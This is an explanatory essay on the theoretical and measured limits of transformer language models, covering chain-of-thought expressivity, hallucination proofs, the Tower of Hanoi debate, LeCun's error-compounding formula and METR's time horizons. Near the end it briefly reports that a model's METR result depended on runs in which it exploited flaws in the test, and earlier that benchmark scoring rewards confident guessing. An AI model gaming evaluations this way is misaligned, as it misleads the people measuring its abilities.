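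The same study tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on synthetic problems from all four levels. The models did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The theorem about single passes can't fully explain these failures, because the third level is soluble, which puts its problems in TC⁰, and because reasoning models like these can also write a chain of thought.

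A model writing a novel is also not limited to a single pass, because it can use the text it has already written. When the narrator mentions that Emma now has the odd coin, that sentence records the state of the story, just as the row of letters records the state of the cups.

### What a chain of thought adds

How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out most of the relationship, and Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey lists the current results. The last column of this table ignores constant factors.

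| Length of chain for a text of n tokens | What a transformer can solve | Length when n is 130,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | 0 |
| log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | 17 |
| n | Every task with finitely many states, including five cups | 130,000 |
| n² | Also whether a route connects two points in a network | 17 billion |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Depends on the power |
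| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Unlimited |

A very short chain adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute, because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. Seventeen yes-or-no tokens, for example, can form only 131,072 chains. A chain as long as the text has too many possible versions to check this way, but a transformer that writes one still can't solve problems that need much more than n² steps, where n is the length of the text.

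A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. To simulate one, the transformer writes a token for each step of the machine, recording its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out from these tokens what the machine would read next. It adds up the moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, searches for the last step at which the machine was there, and takes the symbol the machine wrote then.

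The exact match with P assumes average-hard attention, logarithmic precision and a slightly more flexible version of the rescaling step in each layer. For softmax attention, Brösamle and Eckstein cite a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that one fixed network can simulate any Turing machine, but the number of tokens it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps simulated. Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction needs only about one token per step, but its network grows slowly as the computation gets longer.

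Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. The transformers solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one they were right only about 20% of the time, the same as guessing among five numbers. A chain of thought also gives a network more to learn from, so the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. These networks did much worse, which suggests that the benefit comes from using the written steps as input.

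Ordinary benchmarks show a similar pattern. Kurtulush compared three language models with 7 to 32 billion weights, with and without a chain of thought. The chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by less than 5 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. The prompts were far too short for Chen, Peng and Wu's bound to apply, so their theorem is at most an analogy for these results.

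### Finite windows and outside memory

One objection to the theorems about Turing machines is that real models have a fixed window and store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so they have only finitely many possible states. If such a model always picks the most probable token and runs for long enough, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, proved that if a fixed-precision transformer has no information about the order of its tokens and never stops writing, it ends up in a loop in which no token appears twice. Most current language models encode order and have a different structure, so this result does not apply to them directly.

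The objection that a transformer has finitely many states is correct, but it applies equally to a laptop. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000, the window can hold about 10^1,280,000 different texts, so a model could run until the end of the universe without having to repeat one. Limited numerical precision need not be an obstacle either. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that their construction works with bfloat16 numbers for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, if the network is deep and wide enough.

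The size of the window is a more serious problem. A chain of 17 billion tokens can't fit into a window of 256,000. One solution is for the model to summarize its work periodically and continue from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that the window then has to hold only about as much as the computation needs to store at any one time, including its input, however many steps it takes. They also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by trial and error. The models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept a single long chain failed beyond a certain length. A larger network helped the models with long chains, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

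Another solution is to keep the notes outside the model. Merrill and Sabharwal mention a 2023 result by Schuurmans on the power of a transformer connected to an external memory. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and gets its power from the tape, and a language model that can read and write files is similar. The files remove the window's limit on how much the system can store. Each forward pass can still use only what fits in the window, so the model has to save the right facts, fetch them when it needs them and copy them without mistakes.

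## Do impossibility proofs explain where real models fail?

Impossibility proofs mostly do not explain where real models fail. Researchers have proved that every language model must get something wrong, that some tasks need more computation than a forward pass provides, and that no efficient method can learn to imitate every behaviour from examples. These results cover much more than the shallow circuits of the last section, and some apply to any computer program, but they rarely predict which mistakes a real model will make. Those mistakes usually come from what the model learned in training, how developers scored it, or how someone designed the test.

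### Every model is wrong about something

People usually call a model's fluent but false statement a hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use a simpler definition. They consider tasks in which every prompt has one correct answer that a computer could work out, and count any other answer as a hallucination. They prove that every model a computer can run hallucinates on at least one such task.

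The proof is a diagonal argument, the method Georg Cantor used to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. We can list the versions of a model that training produces as M1, M2, M3 and so on, and we can also list all possible prompts. We then define a task whose correct answer to the first prompt is anything other than M1's answer, to the second prompt anything other than M1's or M2's, and so on. The task is legitimate because a computer can work out these answers by running the versions. M2 is wrong on every prompt from the second onwards, M3 is wrong on every prompt from the third, and every version is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

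Cossio (2025) notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that the theorem holds for any architecture, training data or style of prompt. No model can therefore eliminate all of its hallucinations by itself, even with a longer chain of thought. Cossio concludes that models need outside help such as document search. Search may well help, but a computer can also run a model combined with a search engine, so the same proof applies to the combination.

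The theorem is weaker because the task depends on the model. Every model fails some task, but the proof builds that task from the model's own answers, and nobody would want it done. Even a pocket calculator hallucinates in this sense. Other proofs use one fixed task, deciding whether a program will ever stop, and show that every model must fail on infinitely many programs. That task is real, but the failures may all be on programs that nobody would write.

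Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be as small as you like. For example, 99.9% of the prompts people send might be below a certain length. There are only finitely many prompts that short, so a model could in principle learn the right answer to each, and all its errors would fall in the other 0.1%. The researchers state in their subtitle that the "innate" inevitability of hallucinations cannot explain practical problems with language models.

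I find this reply convincing as an answer to the theorem, though it is just as remote from practice.

The proof relies on a table of answers that would be far too large to learn, and it assumes that future prompts resemble past ones. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that errors become unavoidable again when new situations keep arising. None of these results gives an error rate for a real model or implies that a given novel must contain a contradiction.

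### Errors that scoring encourages

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to practice by considering facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share that never appeared, and a model can only guess at those. The result assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that things it rates 70% likely are true about 70% of the time.

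Unlike the diagonal argument, this one connects the error rate to something measurable in the data. It also allows a model to avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed table and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This does not contradict Xu and colleagues, who would count "I don't know" as an error whenever a correct answer exists.

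Models often guess anyway, and Kalai and colleagues mainly blame the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. If benchmarks instead deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's average score only when its chance of being right was above t. With t at 75%, for example, the penalty would be three points.

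OpenAI, where most of the authors worked, illustrated the problem with two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Most of those errors could have been avoided without getting around any theorem.

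### Tasks that cost more than a forward pass

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Sikka and Sikka argue that a model must hallucinate when a prompt asks for a computation that needs n³ steps or more for an input of size n. A transformer takes roughly N² · d steps to process a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems solvable in about n³ steps cannot be solved in about n². Sikka and Sikka add that a model can't reliably check such work either, which matters for AI agents that are supposed to verify each other's results.

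The argument is sound for some problems if the model has a single forward pass and the input is long enough, but it does not apply to one of the paper's examples, multiplying two matrices. Two n-by-n matrices take up at least 2n² tokens, so if N is the input length in tokens, the n³ steps of the schoolbook method grow no faster than N^1.5, which is slower than the model's N² budget. Small cases also fit well within the budget. Multiplying two 10-by-10 matrices takes 1,000 multiplications, while a model with three billion weights does billions of operations for every token. Whether the model uses those operations to multiply correctly depends on its training.

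More importantly, a model that writes more tokens does more computing. With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can in theory solve any problem in P, which includes every problem solvable in n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka reply that reasoning models have token budgets far too small for many such tasks. This is often true, but a token budget is a practical limit that developers can raise, and a model that can use a calculator or run code needs few tokens. Some of their other examples, such as listing every combination of a set of items, would overwhelm an ordinary computer too.

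### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and it only has to do so somewhat more often than chance. Assuming a widely believed conjecture from complexity theory, they prove that this is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of the problem's size.

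The proof works by reduction: it shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is to decide, given examples from some source, whether a small program fits them perfectly or no small program beats chance. An efficient learner would solve this problem, because one could run it and check whether the program it found beat chance. So if the problem is intractable, learning is too.

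The proof's weakness is that it allows any source of examples, including one designed to hide its pattern, as a cipher does. This generality makes the decision problem hard. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that human behaviour is one particular source and that the proof treats it as arbitrary without justification. Repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for a learning system's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it picks up most easily.

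Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. The proof does not depend on how people behave, so the same reasoning would show that a program cannot learn to recognise cats in photographs. Language models also predict human text far better than chance, which is hard to explain if human text is as hard to learn as the output of a good cipher. There may be parts of human thinking that no practical method can learn from examples, but this theorem does not identify any.

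### What training finds

Some proofs do explain observed failures, and the most useful ones concern learnability. Parity is the clearest case, because suitable weights exist but training does not find them. Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

The sensitivity of a function is the number of input symbols that would each change the answer if altered alone. Parity has a sensitivity of 101 on a string of 101 bits, because flipping any bit changes the answer. A majority vote among 101 bits has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a single bit matters only when the vote is nearly tied. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer computes a very sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its weights ruin the result. Training tends to settle on weights where small changes do little harm, so it is unlikely to reach such a fragile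 solution. For parity, a chain of thought avoids this problem by keeping a running answer, so that each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and the next input.

A network can also learn a task and still fail when the problems get longer. Huang and colleagues studied this with puzzles made of short clauses, each defining one variable as a change to another. The model follows the chain of clauses and writes down each value. They proved that ordinary training teaches a one-layer transformer to do this, even when the changes are rearrangements of five objects, as in the cup game.

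How far the skill extends depends on the puzzle. If only one possible change leads from one value to another, as with turning a clock hand, a model trained on short chains can solve far longer ones. With rearrangements of five objects, it can solve chains only up to a fixed multiple of its training length, because attention has to pick out the right clause at each step. Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 move an object from place 1 to place 4, so clauses that share this move draw attention away from the right one.

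More training can fix this. Huang and colleagues repeatedly had the model solve problems somewhat longer than those it had trained on, then trained it on its own solutions. They proved that the solvable length doubles each round, up to a maximum set by the network's size, so going from 2 steps to 1,024 takes nine rounds. Their experiments showed the same pattern. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the early limit came from the training.

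### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo (2026) claims almost the opposite in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*. Guo argues that a transformer's architecture sets a depth of reasoning beyond which accuracy collapses, and that training cannot change this depth. Across twelve models, Guo puts this horizon at 19 to 31 steps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report the same range for a mostly different set of twelve, in a conference paper with the same main title.

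In the paper's main experiment, a model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours, writing out the row after each swap. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and a model's horizon is the depth at which its success rate falls to 50%. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of puzzles that needed up to 10 swaps, 43% of those that needed 21 to 30, and under 7% of those that needed more than 50. Horizons ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, models succeeded 17% to 42% of the time alone and 76% to 94% of the time when they could call a program that solves the puzzle.

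The decline appears to be real for these models. The experiment capped each answer at 8,192 visible tokens, but GPT-4o's answers averaged about 1,850, so the cap probably explains little of the decline. The advice to use a tool for long exact calculations is sensible, but the claim that architecture fixes the horizon needs testing.

The thesis offers a formula for computing the horizon from the architecture alone:

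horizon ≈ 2.74 · ln(layers) · √ln(width)

Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The thesis and the paper tested some of the same designs on different tasks, so one can check whether the horizon stays the same across tasks.

| Design | Formula | Measured in the thesis | Measured in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion weights | 26 | 25 to 27 | 19 |
| Llama 3 and 3.1, 8 billion weights | 27 | 27 to 29 | 20 |
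| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 36 | Not tested | 28 |

The thesis used addition, proof checking and finding a path through a grid, while the paper's figures are for the row puzzle. The same architecture has a horizon about seven steps shorter on tasks like the row puzzle. The thesis also reports that on a different planning problem, stacking blocks, models managed fewer than two steps where its theory allowed 89.

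The thesis also measures depth inconsistently. It defines depth as the number of tokens in the chain multiplied by the number of layers, so a 32-layer model would pass a horizon of 27 with its first token. The experiments instead vary the number of digits, the length of the proof or the length of the path. The thesis also reports a horizon of 19 on addition for GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, which is hard to believe. OpenAI reported in 2020 that a version of GPT-3 about a hundred times larger than GPT-2 Small got two-digit sums right only about half the time, though without a chain of thought.

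The proof that training cannot help has a more basic flaw. Fine-tuning does not change the architecture, so a model has the same upper bound on the information it can carry before and after. But this does not imply that its horizon stays the same, as the proof claims, because two models with the same upper bound can carry different amounts of information. The models are also far below the bound. Guo and colleagues estimate that a single attention layer in a large model could convey about 18,425 bits, while specifying the order of 16 items takes about 44.

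The next part of the proof assumes that errors grow in the fine-tuned model just as they did in the original. But the thesis supports its assumptions about errors partly by measuring the weights of trained models, and training changes those weights. Its derivation makes the horizon proportional to (1/ε) · ln(1/(2ε)), where ε is the baseline error rate per step, and then treats ε as a constant. If training cut ε from 2% to 0.2%, the horizon would be about 17 times longer.

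Even if the theorem were correct, it would allow a good deal of improvement. Guo calculates that a fine-tuned model with a horizon of 27 could be up to about 68% accurate at depth 40. By the same calculation, it could reach 50% at depth 54, doubling its horizon.

The paper makes a weaker claim than the thesis. It describes its results as consistent with an architectural ceiling and concedes that training can lower the baseline error, which affects the horizon most. In its fitted curve for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Removing the 2% would move the horizon from 22 steps to about 37, and the paper does not prove that training cannot reduce the rise as well. The paper suggests that the error rate may rise because attention spreads too thinly as the chain gets longer, but the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise.

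Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 worked solutions. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 92.7% on puzzles of up to 10 swaps, but only from 18.4% to 19.3% on those deeper than 20. This shows that one modest fine-tuning method failed on one small model, and Guo and colleagues say that larger models and datasets are needed to tell whether the cause is limited capacity or too little data. Huang and colleagues' self-training is a counterexample to the broader claim, since it greatly extended a transformer's reach without changing its architecture. Guo and colleagues' ranking of models also suggests that training matters. The four models with the longest horizons include o3-mini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which had extra training in reasoning, and o3-mini beat the larger o3.

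Neither document has much bearing on whether a model can write a novel. The paper explicitly makes no prediction about creative writing, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways and has no single correct state for the model to lose track of.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A test can also make a practical limit look like a deeper one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. The paper drew wide attention as evidence that such models do not really reason. Its best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. Before you can move the largest disk, you have to move all the others out of the way, and afterwards you have to move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles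 the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need 2^N − 1 moves.

On small puzzles, models without a chain of thought matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near this collapse, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

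Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude Opus as a co-author and which Lawsen later described as a joke that got out of hand. One of its criticisms is that large towers need more output than the models could produce. Apple allowed 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, the list of moves grows like this:

| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
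|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million |

Failures at 13 disks or more are therefore not evidence about reasoning. But accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the full list of moves would have fitted several times over. Lawsen's reply claimed that the list would stop fitting at fewer disks, but only because it overestimated how fast the token count grows. Its better objection was that Apple's scoring counted models as failing the puzzle when they stopped early and explained that the full list would be too long.

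Another criticism, that Apple marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles, is entirely correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. This does not explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

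Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they wrote it correctly. They evidently knew the method, but it appears in many textbooks, so this may show recall more than reasoning. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When the river-crossing puzzles were all solvable, models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still struggled at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages, so the output limit did not fully explain the failures.

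Apple's results are also evidence against a single horizon of 19 to 31 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but only about five in the river crossing. A puzzle's difficulty clearly depends on more than the number of steps. Apple's researchers suggest that the training data may have included few large river crossings.

Later work got much further. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. The prompt supplied the strategy, each call to the model produced a single move, and the system chose each move by majority vote over repeated calls. Newer models still fail when they have to keep track of everything by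 themselves, as GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 did on the harder tracking problems described in the last section.

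## Do small errors make long outputs fail?

Small errors make a long output fail if a single error is enough to ruin it and nothing repairs errors along the way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since at least 2023 that both conditions hold for language models, so their long outputs are bound to go wrong because the chance of avoiding every error shrinks with length. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies much better to a long sum, where one uncorrected mistake usually makes the answer wrong, than to a novel, which can still be good with small errors in it.

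### LeCun's argument

Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that nothing can bring the text back. An output of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that LeCun presented this formula at New York University in September 2025 and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun also said that "Auto-Regressive LLMs", which write token by token, "are doomed".

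For a novel of 130,000 tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Error rate e | Average tokens per error | Chance of a novel with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | About 2 in a million |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 27% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 88% |

An even chance of a flawless novel would require no more than about one error in 188,000 tokens.

The formula puts no lower limit on e, so it sets no in-principle bound for a book of fixed length. It also applies beyond neural networks. A human novelist who makes one slip in every 10,000 words has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing a flawless 100,000-word draft. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) makes a similar point about world models, which predict how an environment will change and are LeCun's preferred alternative. Their predictions are imperfect too, so their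 errors would also build up.

### Independence, recovery and correctness

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some books are harder to keep consistent than others. Suppose a model averages 10 errors per 100,000 tokens, but makes only 1 per 100,000 on the 90% of novels with simple plots and 91 per 100,000 on the 10% with complicated ones. About a quarter of its novels would then contain no errors, compared with 2 in a million if every novel had the average rate. Dependence can also make long outputs more likely to fail, for example if the error rate rises as a text gets longer.

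According to Sawtell-Rickson, LeCun has conceded that independence is a strong assumption. Sawtell-Rickson also tested whether a model can recover from an error. Given the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple", a small Llama 3 model corrected Apple to Facebook, but in some other attempts it continued with a false version. Reasoning models often correct themselves in a chain of thought, so the chance of a right final answer can rise as the text gets longer.

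A better version of LeCun's argument is that models can recover from errors but may not learn to do so from finished human text. After a mistake that people rarely make, a model has to continue a text unlike any in its training data. The web is full of grammatical mistakes followed by normal sentences, so a model can learn to carry on after one. But published novels leave out their authors' abandoned drafts, so they offer few examples of how to repair a plot. Reinforcement learning can help because it trains a model on its own attempts, including the bad ones.

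The formula also assumes a single standard of correctness. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, but a story can continue in many acceptable ways, and readers enjoy novels that contain mistakes. Most tokens in a novel are unlikely to cause a contradiction. If only 500 of them depend on some distant detail, as in the invented example from the section on text prediction, then n for this kind of error is 500. A model that got one such detail in a thousand wrong would write a novel with none of these contradictions 61% of the time.

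### A model with repair

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model in which text moves back and forth between a correct state and an error state. Miranda reports no results, but the mathematics is simple. Let errors begin at rate a per token while the text is correct, and let repairs happen at rate r per token while it is in error. In the long run, the text must enter the error state as often as it leaves. If x is the share of text in error, this means that (1 − x) · a = x · r, so

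x = a / (a + r)

The share of text affected by errors does not depend on the text's length. If a is 0.0001 and r is 0.01, an error begins about every 10,000 tokens and lasts about 100, so about 1% of the text is affected. A novel of 130,000 tokens would have about 13 errors affecting 1,300 tokens in all. A book ten times as long would have about ten times as many errors, but the affected share would still be about 1%.

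LeCun's formula is also correct for this novel. The chance that it contains no errors is still about 2 in a million, but 99% of it is fine. Which figure matters depends on whether a single error spoils the whole output.

For a text that starts out correct, the chance of being in the error state after n tokens is

a / (a + r) · [1 − (1 − a − r)^n]

With the rates above, this settles at about 1% within 500 tokens. If r is zero, it becomes 1 − (1 − a)^n, which is LeCun's result. Slow repair is nearly as bad as no repair, since half of the text would be in error in the long run if r were 0.0001, the same as a.

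### Which errors can a book recover from?

A clumsy sentence or a wrong word usually stops mattering within a paragraph. Later text can also repair some factual errors. If a character who was an only child in chapter 2 mentions a sister in chapter 9, the author can reveal that the character lied. This works only if the author notices the contradiction, and readers will tire of it if it happens often.

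A writing system that can revise earlier chapters can also delete the sister. How much work a repair takes depends on how much of the book relies on the mistake. If a detective story gives the murderer an unbreakable alibi in chapter 3, and 20 later chapters build on that alibi, the author may have to rewrite most of the book. An early chapter that gives away the ending is easy to fix in a draft, but not once readers have seen it. Other faults, such as a dull premise or a story that slowly loses its direction, don't begin at a particular token, so neither formula describes them well.

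LeCun's formula still applies to errors that nobody can repair, but its error rate should count only those errors. If 1% of the errors in the example above were permanent, they would occur at a rate of one per million tokens, and 88% of novels would have none. These rates are invented, and the example leaves open whether the number of contradictions in real stories grows faster than the stories' length.

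### Adding up a long list

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how errors build up in a task that leaves little room for repair or interpretation. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the necessary knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

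If a model gets each step right with constant probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

LeCun's arithmetic also shows how much a lower error rate helps. At an accuracy of 99% per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a single-step test can therefore make a model useful for much longer tasks.

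Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but without a chain of thought even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Their accuracy on individual steps also declined as the task went on, so assuming a constant error rate was too optimistic.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was right, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect when the history had no errors. But wrong answers in the history made even these models less accurate, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This may happen because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and more mistakes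 are a likely continuation of a history full of them.

Self-conditioning can't affect the chance of a flawless output, because it begins only after the first mistake. From then on, it makes further mistakes more likely. If the same thing happens in fiction, a weak chapter makes the next one more likely to be weak.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helped. Other remedies were less successful:

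- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the older text no longer matters.
- Asking the model to recheck its total each turn gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and sometimes contained new arithmetic errors.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

The researchers also asked models to add up a list in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the models tested could add more than six numbers. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. Sinha and colleagues describe these as findings about the models of the time, not as properties of transformers.

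### The same steps in a longer task

A model can make more errors on the opening steps of a task when the whole task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had models start with a number and repeatedly multiply it by an entry from one list and add an entry from another. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

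Zhao found a larger drop, about 32 percentage points, between 48 and 96 steps in a second model, gpt-oss-20b. The longer lists in the prompt were the largest single cause of the drop in both models, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. A model therefore has no single error rate that one can measure on short tasks and put into LeCun's formula.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This supports dividing long work into pieces, as long as something verifies each result before the next piece uses it.

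### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. Skilled people first do the tasks, most of which involve software, and METR uses their times to measure difficulty. It then runs each agent several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

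Horizons have grown quickly. In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's newest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

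The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few tasks that long. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, and it has since added longer ones. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating can also distort the results. METR (2026) found that its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test.

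Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's main tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, but its November update added some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on software therefore does not mean that a model can write good fiction that would take a person a week.

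### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results follow from a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need. An agent's 50% horizon would then be its half-life, as with a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts horizons at other success rates:

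| Success rate required | Longest task, compared with the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 |
| 90% | About 1/7 |
| 99% | About 1/70 |

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of the model's 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which fits the prediction less well. Both comparisons are imperfect tests because METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, so the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% figure, as METR (2026) cautions.

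Human success rates declined more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure would predict. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant risk would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures may mix people of different ability.

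*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) drops the assumption that the risk of failure is constant, following an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The risk of failure is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

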